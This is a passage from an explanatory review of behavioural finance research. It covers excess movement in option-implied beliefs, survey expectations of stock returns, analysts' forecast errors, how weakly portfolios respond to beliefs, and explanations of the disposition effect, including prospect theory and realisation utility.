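They applied the test to options on the Standard and Poor's 500 index from January 1996 to December 2018, using 4.3 million option prices. For each option expiry date, they divided the possible market returns into ranges of five percentage points and compared neighbouring ranges. For instance, one risk-neutral probability was that the market return would be between −5% and 0% relative to the risk-free rate, given that it was between −5% and 5%. Errors in recorded prices also look like movement, so they estimated the errors' effect from minute-by-minute quotes on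 30 randomly chosen days and subtracted it.

Movement exceeded initial uncertainty by 123% on average. Risk aversion alone could explain this only if $\phi$ were about 55 for market returns just five percentage points apart. For an investor who lives off the market index, that means a relative risk aversion of 1,075, with a lower confidence limit of 175. Mehra and Prescott had considered values up to 10. For five of the seven pairs of ranges in the main analysis, no value of $\phi$ fitted the point estimates. Risk aversion could be more ordinary for the two pairs nearest the centre, where the lower confidence limits were 22 and 24.

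The excess was almost ten times the initial uncertainty from 1996 to 2000, but there was none from 2016 to 2018, so the result may describe some periods much better than others. In the latest version of the paper, *Excess Movement in Option-Implied Beliefs*, Augenblick and Lazarus (2025) still find that movement routinely exceeds the limits, and they conclude that the index itself is too volatile.

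### The assumption that remains

The test assumes that $\phi$ stays constant over an option's life, which is at most a year in these data. If investors always thought the two states equally likely but $\phi$ swung between 9 and 1/9, the option's price would again swing between $0.90 and $0.10, even though beliefs had not changed. This is the same offset between beliefs and discount factors as before, but here it arises through changes over time.

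The assumption is still much weaker than the constant discount rate in Shiller's original test. Interest rates and the amount of risk in the market can change. Investors can even become more risk averse overall as prices fall, if the relative value of money in two neighbouring outcomes stays the same. The assumption fails in Campbell and Cochrane's habit model, where that relative value depends on the path of consumption, but when Augenblick and Lazarus simulated the model, movement stayed within their limits.

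They explain that $\phi$ cannot vary freely if investors are rational, because it depends on what investors expect money to be worth in each final state, and rational expectations do not rise and fall predictably. In other simulations $\phi$ began at 3 and could end anywhere from 1 to 9, but expected movement rose by only 0.015 on average, compared with initial uncertainty of 0.25. In the option data, months with more excess movement tended to follow high market returns and to have unusually high or low prices relative to dividends. Excess movement had no detectable relation to the volatility of a standard measure of risk aversion. These results favour overreaction by investors, though that conclusion depends on how well the measure captures changes in $\phi$.

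Even if $\phi$ is constant, the test rejects rational expectations rather than Bayes' rule. A wrong starting probability cannot usually produce this much movement, but quasi-Bayesian investors who overrate the accuracy of news could. The test also concerns the belief of the market as a whole, which will swing if optimists and pessimists take turns having the most influence on prices, even if none of them change their minds.

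Probability weighting is harder to exclude. Under the 1992 formula, an investor treats a 5% chance as a 13% chance, multiplying the odds by 2.9, but treats a 50% chance as a 42% chance, multiplying them by 0.7. As a result, $\phi$ appears to change with the true probability, even if the investor's beliefs are correct and their preferences never change. Too much movement in option prices is therefore strong evidence against a rational investor with stable risk aversion, but it does not by itself show that the investor's beliefs are wrong.

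## Whether investors act on the expectations they report

Economists can rarely separate beliefs from preferences using prices alone, but they can also ask investors what they expect. If the answers are sincere, comparing them with what happened later shows belief errors directly. Most surveys cover share returns or firms' earnings. Investors can be optimistic about one without being optimistic about the other, because the share price may already reflect the expected earnings, as in the 1998 earnings model.

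Adam and Nagel (2022), in *Expectations Data in Asset Pricing*, show that a mistaken forecast of payments can look like a reward for risk. For an asset that costs $P$ and makes a single payment $D$,

$$E[R]-R_f=\left(\tilde E[R]-R_f\right)+\frac{E[D]-\tilde E[D]}{P},$$

where $R$ is the return, $R_f$ is the riskless return, $E$ is the correct expectation and $\tilde E$ is the investors' own. Suppose investors ignore the good news in the first section's example, expect the share to end at 98 on average, and pay 98. Ignoring interest, they expect a return of zero. The correct expectation is 106.8, so an economist who studies many such shares will find an average return of 9%. Without a survey, the economist might conclude that investors had demanded 9% for bearing risk.

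### Expected returns after prices rise

Greenwood and Shleifer (2014), in *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, compared six American surveys about the future return on the stock market.

| Survey | Respondents | Years | Observations | Variation explained by the past year's return | Correlation with dividend-price ratio | Correlation with flows into share funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
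| Gallup | Individual investors | 1996–2011 | 135 | 61% | −0.33 | 0.69 |
| Graham and Harvey | Chief financial officers | 2000–2011 | 42 | 13% | −0.44 | 0.71 |
| American Association of Individual Investors | Its members | 1987–2011 | 294 | 14% | −0.31 | 0.42 |
| Investors Intelligence | Investment newsletters | 1963–2011 | 588 | 19% | −0.19 | 0.20 |
| Shiller | Individual investors | 1996–2011 | 132 | 0% | −0.55 | 0.51 |
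| Michigan | Households | 2000–2005 | 22 | 19% | −0.57 | 0.40 |

In the Gallup survey, which usually had more than 700 respondents, a 20% rise in the market over the past year raised the expected return for the next year by about 1.8 percentage points. Expectations were highest, at 14.3%, in January 2000, close to the peak of the technology boom, and lowest, at 3.9%, in February 2009, a month before the market reached its low.

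Rational models imply the opposite pattern. Returns are higher on average after prices have been low relative to dividends, and rational investors should know this, so their answers should rise with the dividend-price ratio. In all six surveys, the answers fell as the ratio rose. The habit model described earlier provides another measure of the return that investors should expect. This measure was also negatively correlated with the answers, at −0.48 for Gallup and −0.53 for the financial officers. A measure based on the ratio of consumption to wealth was unrelated to the answers in most of the surveys.

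Respondents relied mainly on recent returns. On average across the surveys, the return from a year earlier counted about a tenth as much as the latest quarter's. Investors in the extrapolation models have a longer memory. Their $\theta$ is about 0.9 per quarter, near the top of the range of 0.33 to 0.92 that Greenwood and Shleifer estimated.

The evidence that these expectations were wrong about the following year's returns is weaker. If they were correct, returns would average one point higher after a forecast that was one point higher. The estimated relation was negative in every survey, but statistically distinguishable from zero only in Investors Intelligence and Michigan.

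### Whether the answers are beliefs

Economists who defend rational expectations have suggested that survey answers do not reflect what respondents actually believe. John Cochrane proposed in 2011 that people may report risk-neutral probabilities, which give extra weight to states where money is scarce. Their answers would then sound pessimistic even if their beliefs were correct.

Adam, Matveev and Nagel (2020), in *Do Survey Expectations of Stock Returns Reflect Risk Adjustments?*, found a simple way to test whether investors' forecasts reflect risk-neutral probabilities or their own beliefs. Under risk-neutral probabilities, every traded asset has the same expected return, the riskless rate. Suppose a share costs 98, the risk-neutral probability that the firm is good is 0.5, and an investor correctly believes the probability is 0.7. The investor would forecast an average of 98 using the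 risk-neutral probability, a return equal to the riskless rate of zero, but 106.8 using the belief, a return of 9%. The test works even if respondents disagree, differ in their tastes or hold biased beliefs.

In surveys of investors, executives and economists from the 1980s onwards, expected returns on shares exceeded the riskless rate by 1 to 5 percentage points. The gap was also predictable, and among individual investors and financial officers it was larger when share prices were high relative to dividends. Both results contradict Cochrane's proposal.

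A milder version is that respondents shade their answers towards bad outcomes because they dislike unknown odds, which would make forecasts too low on average. But average forecasts were close to average returns, and respondents were too optimistic about as often as too pessimistic. The two adjustments with a plausible economic motive both fail, but Adam, Matveev and Nagel admit that they cannot exclude every mixture of belief and preference, since a theorist free to change the weights on each state could reproduce any set of answers.

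### Regressing errors on revisions

The second section mentioned a test that regresses forecast errors on the latest revisions. To see what its slope measures, suppose news arrives that should change a forecast by $R$, and the forecaster changes it by $kR$ instead. If the old forecast was right, the later error, actual minus forecast, is $(1-k)R$ plus the effect of news that nobody had yet seen. That later news is unrelated to $R$. Regressing the error on the revision $kR$ therefore gives a slope of

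$$b=\frac{1-k}{k}.$$

A forecaster who revises by the right amount has a slope of zero. One who revises by half as much as the news warrants has a slope of 1, and one who revises by twice as much has a slope of −0.5. By this formula, the earlier coefficient of 0.34 for American interest rates means that forecasters revised by about three-quarters of the right amount.

Averaging forecasts can disguise overreaction. Suppose news should raise forecasts by 10, but half of all analysts see it and raise theirs by 12, while the other half miss it and change nothing. The average forecast rises by 6, which looks like underreaction even though the analysts who saw the news overreacted. Recording errors can instead look like overreaction. If someone enters a forecast of 10 as 12, the revision is 2 too high and the later forecast error is 2 too low, which pushes the slope from a regression of errors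 on revisions below zero.

Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (2024), in *What Hundreds of Economic News Events Say About Belief Overreaction*, estimate that investors overreact to every kind of economic shock, yet the market may underreact to an event that combines good and bad news. For example, an announcement's news of higher earnings might justify a price rise of 10, and its news of higher interest rates a fall of 6. If investors exaggerate the rise to 12 and the fall to 10, the price rises by 2 when it should rise by 4.

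Barberis writes that average survey forecasts of most economic variables underreact, but those of long-term earnings growth overreact.

### Analysts' forecasts of long-term growth

Long-term growth forecasts seem to matter most for share prices. In *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2024) collected stock analysts' forecasts for firms in the Standard and Poor's 500 index from December 1981. They took the median forecast of each firm's earnings growth over the next three to five years and weighted firms by market value.

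When analysts raised these forecasts, they were later disappointed. A one-year revision that was one standard deviation larger was followed by a forecast error about half a standard deviation lower and a five-year market return about 0.4 standard deviations lower (roughly 12%). The level of the forecast alone explained 25% of the variation in five-year returns.

Forecasts of growth over the next year explained only 3%, but they are closely related to prices. DeLaO and Myers (2021) report in *Subjective Cash Flow and Discount Rate Expectations* that expected growth in dividends and earnings accounts for at least 93% of the variation in the market's price-dividend ratio and 63% of that in its price-earnings ratio, while expected returns vary little. This relation can arise even when investors make no mistake. Suppose a recession halves a firm's earnings from 10 to 5, everyone correctly expects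 them to recover next year, and the share price stays at 150. Expected growth rises to 100% and the price-earnings ratio doubles from 15 to 30.

Because five-year returns overlap, 34 years of monthly data contain only about seven separate periods, and the technology boom is one of them. Bordalo and colleagues therefore repeated the test on individual firms, with more than 370,000 observations, and controlled for effects common to all firms in a given year. Upward revisions still came before disappointing earnings and low returns, even without the years 1998 to 2002 and 2007 to 2009. The effect on returns was much smaller, and the forecasts explained only about 1% of the variation in returns.

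### What a machine could have known

A slope estimated from forty years of data can reveal an error that forecasters could not have noticed at the time, which was the objection from structural uncertainty in the second section. Machine learning allows a fairer comparison. To judge a forecast from January 2005, a researcher fits a statistical model to data available by December 2004, uses it to forecast the same earnings, and repeats this each month. If the analyst forecast 12, the model's forecast was 10, and earnings were 9, then 2 of the analyst's error of 3 was avoidable and the other 1 was surprise. The researcher can also measure the analyst's bias before the outcome is known and test whether it predicts returns.

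In *Man versus Machine Learning* (2023), Jules van Binsbergen, Xiao Han and Alejandro Lopez-Lira compared analysts' earnings forecasts with those of a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. They found that analysts were too optimistic on average, and more so about distant earnings. Shares whose analyst forecasts were most optimistic compared with the random forest's had low returns afterwards.

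The machine's forecast may accidentally use information from the future. Yingguang Zhang, Yandi Zhu and Juhani Linnainmaa re-examined this study and attributed its large trading profits to such a leak, because the profits disappeared when they removed it. Even a careful researcher can benefit from hindsight in less obvious ways. Agencies often revise official statistics after first publishing them. The researcher may choose a method because it is known to work on these data. And an investor in 1985 could not have used a random forest, because Leo Breiman published the method in 2001. If investors forecast less accurately than the machine, that shows a better forecast was possible in principle, but not that they broke Bayes' rule.

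### Whether forecasts follow prices

Analysts may raise their forecasts because a share has gone up. If so, their errors would match price movements even if investors had rational beliefs. To test whether analysts do this, Chaudhry (2024), in *The Impact of Prices on Analyst Cash Flow Expectations*, looked for price changes unrelated to a firm's prospects.

One source was the yearly reshuffling of the Russell share indices. Each June, the 1,000 largest firms by market value go into one index and the next 2,000 into another. Historically, more institutional money followed the index of smaller firms, so a firm that fell just below the cut-off attracted buyers and its share price rose. For every 1% rise in price, analysts raised their earnings forecasts for the next one to four years by 0.4%.

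The other source was money flowing into mutual funds, which tend to spend it on more of the shares they already own. A 1% rise in price from this source lifted earnings forecasts by 0.2% and long-term growth forecasts by 0.05 percentage points. Analysts did not reverse these increases over the following year. Overall, Chaudhry attributes 60% of the relation between prices and long-term growth forecasts to the effect of prices on analysts. For forecasts of earnings over one to four years, the share is 40%.

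Analysts' own explanations also support this. Ben-David and Chinco (2024), in *Expected EPS × Trailing P/E*, read analysts' explanations of how they calculated their price targets and found that most multiply expected earnings per share by the firm's recent price-earnings ratio. An analyst who expects earnings of 5 per share and uses a ratio of 20 sets a target of 100. If market enthusiasm raises the ratio to 40, the target rises to 200, even though the analyst's view of the firm hasn't changed.

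Bordalo and colleagues anticipated the objection and found that long-term growth forecasts still predicted returns after they controlled for the price-dividend ratio, though the coefficient fell by nearly half. Analysts also raised these forecasts after strong earnings growth, whatever had happened to share prices. This shows that analysts do not simply copy the market, but prices could still cause much of the movement in their forecasts.

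Another of their tests is easier to challenge. They removed the part of later returns associated with later changes and errors in growth forecasts, and found that the price-dividend ratio then predicted five-year returns only a fifth as strongly. They concluded that most of the ratio's predictive power came from the correction of mistaken beliefs. But if analysts lower their forecasts because prices have fallen, this procedure also removes price falls caused by something other than that correction.

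In the 2025 published version, Chaudhry adds a model in which investors are fully rational and only analysts are biased, because analysts learn from prices that move with the required return. The model matches the main facts about analysts' forecasts, so analysts' errors are not by themselves evidence that investors make errors. Both sets of experiments concern differences between firms, so they don't establish how far prices drive forecasts for the whole market.

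### Professionals and households

Professional investors often expect high returns when prices are low, as rational models predict. Gandhi, Gormsen and Lazarus (2023), in *Excess Persistence in Return Expectations*, attribute part of the disagreement between surveys to how far ahead respondents were asked to forecast. The financial officers Greenwood and Shleifer studied were optimistic about the next year when prices were high. In a later sample from the same survey, financial officers expected higher returns over years two to ten when prices were low relative to earnings. They may have understood that cheap shares would eventually do well, but thought the recovery would take time to begin.

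These expectations can be right about direction and still not be rational. Suppose a forecaster expects shares to return 5% over six months and 11% over a year, which implies a forecast of about 6% for the second half of the year. Six months later, the forecaster should on average still expect 6% for the next six months, because rational people cannot predict how their own beliefs will change. Comparing the two forecasts tests rationality without assuming what the correct forecast was. In a survey of professional forecasters from 1992 to 2022, the later forecast fell short of the implied one by an additional 0.19 percentage points for each extra point in the implied forecast. In crises, the forecasters expected returns to stay high for too long.

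Gandhi and colleagues found the same pattern in option prices from 20 markets. They estimate that it explains nearly half of the fall in share prices in the 2008 crisis and nearly all of the fall in early 2020, but only a tenth of the ordinary variation in the price-dividend ratio.

Some professional investors act on their expectations. Ammer, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Visible Hands*, found that, at Chinese mutual funds, managers' growth expectations affected how much they invested in shares, which moved share prices in the short run. The funds' investments also helped bring prices more closely into line with firms' later earnings. Together with the household surveys, these findings fit the mixture of naive and sophisticated investors that Thesmar and Verner (2026) described.

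### Small changes in holdings

The private investors whose forecasts look least rational seem to act on them only weakly. In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021) surveyed a large panel of wealthy individual investors and matched their answers to records of their holdings, trades and log-ins. Optimists held more shares, but each extra percentage point of expected return was associated with only about 0.7 percentage points more of the portfolio in shares.

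A standard formula shows how small this is. A rational investor with constant relative risk aversion $\gamma$ who can trade freely puts the following fraction of wealth into shares:

$$w=\frac{\tilde E[R]-R_f}{\gamma\sigma^2}$$

With risk aversion $\gamma$ of 4 and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 20%, an extra percentage point of expected return raises $w$ by 6.25 points, about nine times the 0.7 points in the data. Matching the data would require a $\gamma$ of about 36.

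Survey answers are imprecise, and this noise makes the relation between forecasts and holdings look weaker than it is. If half of the variation in stated beliefs were noise, the true response would be 1.4 points, which is still far too small. Inattention explains more than noise does. The response was stronger among investors who traded often, paid attention to their accounts or were confident in their forecasts. Changes in beliefs did not predict when investors would trade, but when they did trade, those changes affected whether they bought or sold and how much.

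In *Insensitive Investors* (2024), Constantin Charles, Cary Frydman and Mete Kilic asked participants in an experiment to forecast an asset's payoffs and value the asset. Even though participants were asked to act immediately, their valuations responded far less to their own forecasts than standard theory implies. The researchers attribute this to imprecise thinking about how to turn a forecast into a valuation, much like the cognitive noise described earlier. If they are right, models in which investors trade fully on their beliefs overstate how much a mistaken forecast affects demand.

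Weak responses by individuals can still have large effects on prices. Between January 2000 and February 2009, the expected return in the Gallup survey fell by about 10 percentage points. If investors adjust their desired shareholding by 0.7 points for each point of expected return, a rise of the same size would increase it by 7 points, say from 60% to 67% of wealth. But investors as a group cannot buy more shares than exist. If the supply of shares and the value of other assets are fixed, shares reach 67% of total wealth only when their price has risen by about 35%. The effect would be smaller if other investors sold as the price rose, as rational ones should.

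Direct estimates for single firms are much lower. Chicago Booth describes a study in which Chaudhry measured how prices moved after analysts' reports changed investors' expectations. He initially estimated that a 1% increase in expected annual growth raised a share's price by 0.07%. Investors can easily replace one firm's shares with another's, so this estimate may not hold for the market as a whole.

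Evidence from outside the stock market suggests that expectations affect aggregate behaviour. Cai (2025), in *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle*, put survey forecasts of income and interest rates into standard models of household spending. The models then reproduced the slow response of total consumption to economic shocks, provided they allowed for differences between households. The forecasts respond too little at first and too much later because forecasters expect current conditions to last. Some of the forecasts come from professional economists, so the result does not show that each household acts on its own beliefs.

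The correlation between optimism and flows into share funds is also hard to interpret, since both rise after high returns. Investors might buy because they expect more gains. They might equally buy because shares have rewarded them before, as in reinforcement learning, or because they have watched others profit. Barberis therefore asks whether what economists call extrapolation is about beliefs at all. An investor may wrongly expect high returns after a boom but buy for another reason. The survey would then correctly record a mistaken belief that did not cause the purchase, and correcting that belief would do little to change what the investor buys.

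## Why investors sell winners and keep losers

Private investors are more likely to sell a share that has risen since they bought it than one that has fallen. In 1985 Hersh Shefrin and Meir Statman named this tendency the disposition effect. A simple explanation based on belief errors is that investors wrongly expect prices to reverse. One based on non-standard preferences is that they dislike selling at a loss, whatever they expect the price to do.

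Shefrin and Statman were responding to Schlarbaum and colleagues, who had found that individual investors' realised returns beat the market and concluded that these investors were good at picking shares. According to the review chapter *Disposition Effect* (2018), Shefrin and Statman suspected that the investors had sold their successful picks and still owned the others. Someone who buys ten shares, sees five gain 20% and five lose 20%, and sells only the gainers will have made a profit on every sale but no profit overall once the unsold shares are counted.

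### Counting gains and losses

A simple count of sales proves little, because in a rising market most shares show a gain, and even an investor who sold at random would mostly sell winners. Odean (1998), in *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses*, therefore compared what investors sold with what they could have sold. On every day when an investor sold something, he put each share in the portfolio into one of four groups: gains realised, losses realised, gains still on paper and losses still on paper. He then calculated

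$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{realised gains}}{\text{realised gains}+\text{paper gains}},\qquad \text{PLR}=\frac{\text{realised losses}}{\text{realised losses}+\text{paper losses}}.$$

In *The Courage of Misguided Convictions*, Barber and Odean (1999) illustrate this with two investors. One owns two winners and three losers, and sells one of each. The other owns two winners and one loser, and sells a winner. Together they realise two of four possible gains and one of four possible losses, so PGR is 1/2 and PLR is 1/4.

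The data came from 10,000 accounts at an American discount broker from 1987 to 1993. Investors in 6,380 of these accounts made 97,483 trades in ordinary shares that the researchers could match to price records.

| | Whole year | January to November | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains realised (PGR) | 14.8% | 15.2% | 10.8% |
| Losses realised (PLR) | 9.8% | 9.4% | 12.8% |

Over the whole year, investors were about 50% more likely to sell a share that was up than one that was down. In 78,000 households at the same broker from 1991 to 1996, investors sold 14.4% of their winners and 8.6% of their losers. The gap remained when Barber and Odean measured it in dollars, so investors were not just taking many small gains and a few large losses.

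Taxes should have had the opposite effect, since selling a loser reduces an investor's tax bill and selling a winner usually increases it. The ratio of PGR to PLR did fall from 2.1 in January to 0.85 in December. Tax seems to explain the low December figure, because that month is the last chance to claim a loss for the year.

The effect does not seem to come only from investors selling winners to stop one share from dominating the portfolio. It remained when Barber and Odean left out sales that investors followed with a purchase within three weeks. It also remained among sales of an investor's entire holding in a share, whereas someone rebalancing would usually sell only part. If selling winners were good portfolio management, sophisticated investors should do it more, but Ravi Dhar and Ning Zhu found in 2006 that they do it less. *Propensity to sell stocks in an artificial stock market*,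 an experiment with students and professional investors, likewise found that experience weakens the effect.

### A belief that prices will turn

An investor who bought a share on good news may sell after a rise, believing the price now reflects the news, and hold after a fall, believing other people have yet to notice it. Or the investor may expect recent price moves to reverse. In experiments that Odean cites, Paul Andreassen found in 1988 that people traded as if they expected short-term reversals.

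Such beliefs were wrong on average. Over the year after each sale, the winners that investors sold returned 3.4 percentage points more than the losers they kept. The gap was already 1 point after four months, and it was 3.6 points after two years. Momentum would produce such a gap. The returns rule out good private information about which shares would recover, but not a mistaken belief in reversal, which would lead to the same trades and the same disappointing results.

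A belief in reversal seems to conflict with the surveys in the previous section, in which most private investors expected the market's recent returns to continue. Investors who extrapolated the returns of single shares in the same way would sell losers and keep winners. The law of small numbers could reconcile the two, since it implies that people expect reversals in a series they think they understand and trends in one they do not. Investors may feel they know what a share they have researched is worth but not what the market is worth. This explanation needs its own evidence, because otherwise a theorist can choose whichever belief fits the trades.

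### Why prospect theory often predicts the opposite

Prospect theory appears to explain the disposition effect easily, because under its value function people are cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses. Suppose an investor buys a share at 100, and its price rises or falls by 20 with equal probability in each of two periods. The investor cares about the total gain or loss at the end. Using the 1992 value function without probability weighting, a gain of 20 is worth 14.0 and a gain of 40 is worth 25.7. If the price is 120 after the first period, selling is worth 14.0 and holding is worth half of 25.7, or 12.8, so the investor sells. If the price is 80, selling is worth −31.4 and holding is worth −28.9, so the investor holds.

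But this investor would never have bought the share, because buying it is worth −7.5 even with the best plan for when to sell. Barberis and Xiong (2009), in *What Drives the Disposition Effect*, showed that the usual argument fails because it ignores the decision to buy. A loss-averse investor buys a share only if its expected return is fairly high, and a return that high is usually enough to make the investor keep it.

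Suppose instead that the price rises by 25 or falls by 15 in each period. Buying the share is now worth 0.4, just enough for the investor to buy it. After a rise, holding is worth 19.4 and selling 17.0. After a fall, holding is worth −18.6 and selling −24.4. The investor holds in both cases, so the disposition effect disappears.

If investors can also choose how many shares to hold, the effect may reverse. Barberis and Xiong give an example with a share that costs 40, has an expected return of 10% a year and a standard deviation of 30%. The investor buys 4.0 shares at the start and can trade again after six months. The investor then raises the holding to 5.1 shares if those six months were good and cuts it to 3.1 if they were bad.

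The good first half produces a gain of about 40. The value function is only slightly curved, so the investor is almost indifferent to risk while the result stays positive and bets nearly the whole gain on the second half. The bad first half produces a loss of about 24, and the investor bets just enough to end slightly above zero if the price recovers. The share had to offer larger gains than losses to be worth buying, so the investor needs more shares to put the gain at risk than to win back the loss.

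Barberis and Xiong then simulated 10,000 such investors with four shares each and counted their trades using Odean's method. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of gains realised, followed by the percentage of losses realised.

| Expected return on each share | 2 trading periods a year | 4 trading periods | 12 trading periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | No purchase | 70 / 25 | 58 / 47 |
| 8% | No purchase | 70 / 25 | 47 / 60 |
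| 10% | 0 / 100 | 43 / 70 | 36 / 69 |
| 12% | 0 / 100 | 28 / 77 | 40 / 66 |

The disposition effect appears when expected returns are low and investors trade often. Frequent trading makes investors less afraid of a loss at the end of the year, so they buy shares with modest expected returns. After a gain, those modest returns no longer justify a large bet.

The investors in this model borrow heavily, which few real investors do. When Barberis and Xiong used a more realistic distribution of returns, investors borrowed far less, but the disposition effect was still absent for a wide range of expected returns. Assuming less loss aversion, which some evidence supports, would not restore the effect either, because investors who mind losses less take larger positions at the start and have to cut them after a fall. A more sharply curved value function does restore it. In the example with the 40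 share, this happens once the exponent falls below 0.77, compared with the standard 0.88.

### Pleasure and pain in the act of selling

In the same paper, Barberis and Xiong found that prospect theory explains the disposition effect better if investors feel gains and losses when they sell. Two separate gains of 20 are worth 27.9 under the value function, more than the 25.7 for a single gain of 40, so an investor who has made money prefers to sell some shares now and some later. Two separate losses of 20 hurt more than one loss of 40, so the investor has no reason to take a loss early. With an expected return of 10%, the investor in this version buys 3.6 shares, reduces the holding to 2.8 after a rise and leaves it unchanged after a fall. This is a disposition effect, although it reverses again at expected returns of 12% or more.

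Barberis and Xiong (2008), in *Realization Utility*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2012, developed the idea and dropped the curved value function. Realisation utility is the pleasure of selling at a gain or the pain of selling at a loss. In their main model it equals

$$u=(1-k)W-B,$$

where $W$ is the value of the holding, $k$ is the cost of selling as a fraction of that value, and $B$ is what the investor paid plus the interest that the money would have earned. The investor receives this utility only after moving the money into something else, because selling a share and buying it straight back does not feel like the end of an investment.

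In this model, a gain and a loss of the same size matter equally, so the disposition effect must come from impatience. If investors discount future pleasure and pain by 8% a year more than the interest rate, a loss of 10 postponed for five years feels like a loss of only 6.7 today. They therefore take gains soon and put off losses. Their best strategy is to sell each share when it reaches a fixed percentage above its purchase price, buy another, and never sell at a loss unless an emergency forces them to. Without transaction costs, they would take every gain as soon as it appeared.

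Assuming that investors care about realised gains and losses departs further from traditional finance than applying prospect theory to annual gains, because a paper gain and a realised gain add the same amount to an investor's wealth. Barberis and Xiong think investors remember their history as a series of episodes, such as buying IBM at $80 and selling it at $100, and judge themselves by how many ended well. They expect realised gains and losses to matter less to institutions, which pay more attention to the return on the whole portfolio.

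The model also predicts that investors will like volatile shares, even some with expected returns below the interest rate, because a volatile share may soon produce a gain they can enjoy by selling, and they can put off selling at a loss. It predicts that they will sell more when a share passes its previous high. If a share once reached 45, everyone who was waiting for 45 or less has already sold, and those waiting for a higher price sell only when it rises further. Mark Grinblatt and Matti Keloharju had found this pattern in Finland in 2001. Their finding does not establish that the model is right, because investors who believe that a record price is bound to fall would also sell at that point. The model's realistic rate of trading is even weaker support, because Barberis and Xiong chose the discount rate to produce it.

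### Experiments in which the correct belief is known

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets how prices move and so knows what participants should believe. Martin Weber and Colin Camerer published such an experiment in 1998, which Barberis and Xiong describe. Participants traded six shares whose chances of rising in each period ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, but did not know which share had which chance. A price rise therefore suggested that a share had one of the higher chances. A share with two more rises than falls was (0.65/0.35)², or 3.4, times as likely to be the best of the six as the worst. Participants should have kept winners and sold losers, but they were about 50% more likely to sell a share that was up than one that was down, much like Odean's investors.

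This shows that they made a mistake, but the mistake might have been to misjudge the odds and expect losers to recover. Weber and Camerer therefore added a treatment in which the experimenter sold participants' shares for them and let them reinvest the money however they liked. Anyone who had kept a loser in the hope of a recovery should have bought it back. Participants did not buy their losers back, which suggests they had kept them because selling would have been painful.

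This is good evidence against a belief in reversal, but inertia could explain part of the change. Participants who did nothing kept their losers before the automatic sale but were left without them after it. Inertia alone, however, would not make people keep losers more often than winners.

In 2014, Cary Frydman, Barberis, Camerer and colleagues looked for realisation utility in the brain by scanning 28 people as they traded in an experimental market. Recent price movements tended to continue, so selling winners was usually a mistake, but participants still showed a strong disposition effect. When they were deciding whether to sell, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that tracks the value of options, varied with the gain or loss they would realise, and this relation was stronger in people with a larger disposition effect. When participants sold at a gain, activity rose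 in the ventral striatum, which responds to good news about rewards.

The purchase price did not affect a share's later price, so beliefs about future prices do not easily explain why brain activity would track the gain since purchase. But the sample was small, and the same brain regions respond to many kinds of reward. A person who believed a winner was about to fall might also be pleased to have sold it.

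### Large losses and the break-even point

If the disposition effect comes from reluctance to take losses, investors should be least willing to sell when their losses are large. Ben-David and Hirshleifer (2011), in *Are Investors Really Reluctant to Realize their Losses*, found that the probability of selling is V-shaped, lowest near the purchase price and increasing with the size of both gains and losses. Among recently bought shares, investors were much more likely to sell a big loser than a small one.

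A V shape can still produce a disposition effect if the probability of selling rises faster with gains than with losses. Suppose an investor's daily probability of selling a share is 0.2%, plus 0.02 percentage points for each 1% of gain or 0.01 percentage points for each 1% of loss. The probability is 0.6% for a share that has gained 20% and 0.4% for one that has lost 20%. The investor is 50% more likely to sell the winner, even though the probability of selling also rises as losses grow and does not jump at the purchase price.

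Ben-David and Hirshleifer found little evidence of a jump in selling at zero profit, and concluded that their results did not clearly show a preference for realising gains. Investors could instead be selling because large price changes have led them to revise their beliefs. They may decide after a sharp rise that the good news is now in the price, or after a sharp fall that buying the share was a mistake.

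The evidence on the jump conflicts. *Prospect Theory and the Disposition Effect* (2026), an article from the investment firm Hull Tactical, describes a 2010 study by Markku Kaustia in which selling rose sharply at the break-even point. Kaustia also calculated that, with standard parameters, an investor who followed prospect theory would not choose to sell at a gain of 5, 10 or even 20%. The jump he found therefore supports the idea that investors get some special satisfaction from selling at a profit, but not the curved value function.

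The absence of a jump would be only weak evidence against realisation utility. Investors with different costs and different degrees of impatience would sell at different gains, so their combined selling would rise gradually above zero. The left arm of the V is a bigger problem, because investors in the model never willingly sell at a loss. *Dynamic Trading with Realization Utility* (Dai, Qin and Wang, 2023) extends the model so that some investors with deep losses sell at once, and those with savings outside the risky asset are more willing to take losses than those who have borrowed. This makes the theory more realistic but also harder to distinguish from one based on changing beliefs. Realisation utility currently better explains why investors sell gains more readily than losses of a similar size, while revised beliefs better explain why they sell more after large price movements in either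 direction.

### Plans to cut losses

Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, compared what people planned to do with what they did, using a series of experiments and records from a broker that included traders' plans. A 2020 draft by Heimer and colleagues reports 190,000 observations from the broker and 940 participants in two experiments. In both the broker records and the experiments, people planned to keep taking risk after gains and to stop after losses, but they took their gains early and kept gambling after losses.

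The plan closely resembles the strategy that Barberis and Xiong derived from prospect theory over annual gains, in which investors buy more after a good first half of the year and cut back after a bad one. That model may therefore describe how people decide to enter a risky investment, though it often fails to describe how they exit. Realisation utility with steady discounting does not explain why investors abandon the plan, because an investor in that model intends from the start to hold losers.

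A stable belief that prices will reverse does not explain this pattern either. Anyone who expected losing shares to recover would have planned to keep them. If people instead formed the belief only after the loss, to avoid an unpleasant sale, they would be revising their beliefs in a direction they could have predicted, which violates Bayes' rule.

Heimer and colleagues also found that more people accepted the risk when they could commit to their original plan. At least some investors therefore seem to expect that they will be tempted to abandon the plan, and would rather remove that option. An investor who thought it wise to hold losers would have no reason to make such a commitment.

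## Whether the departures are mistakes

In their 2003 survey, Barberis and Thaler described investors who depart from Bayes' rule as failing to update correctly, but described the choices of investors who depart from subjective expected utility (SEU) only as "normatively questionable". The second judgement is milder, since a questionable choice may turn out to be reasonable. The difference needs a defence, because philosophers have supported both rules with the same kind of argument, that a trader with no extra knowledge of the world could take money from anyone who breaks the rule.

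### A sure loss from misusing news

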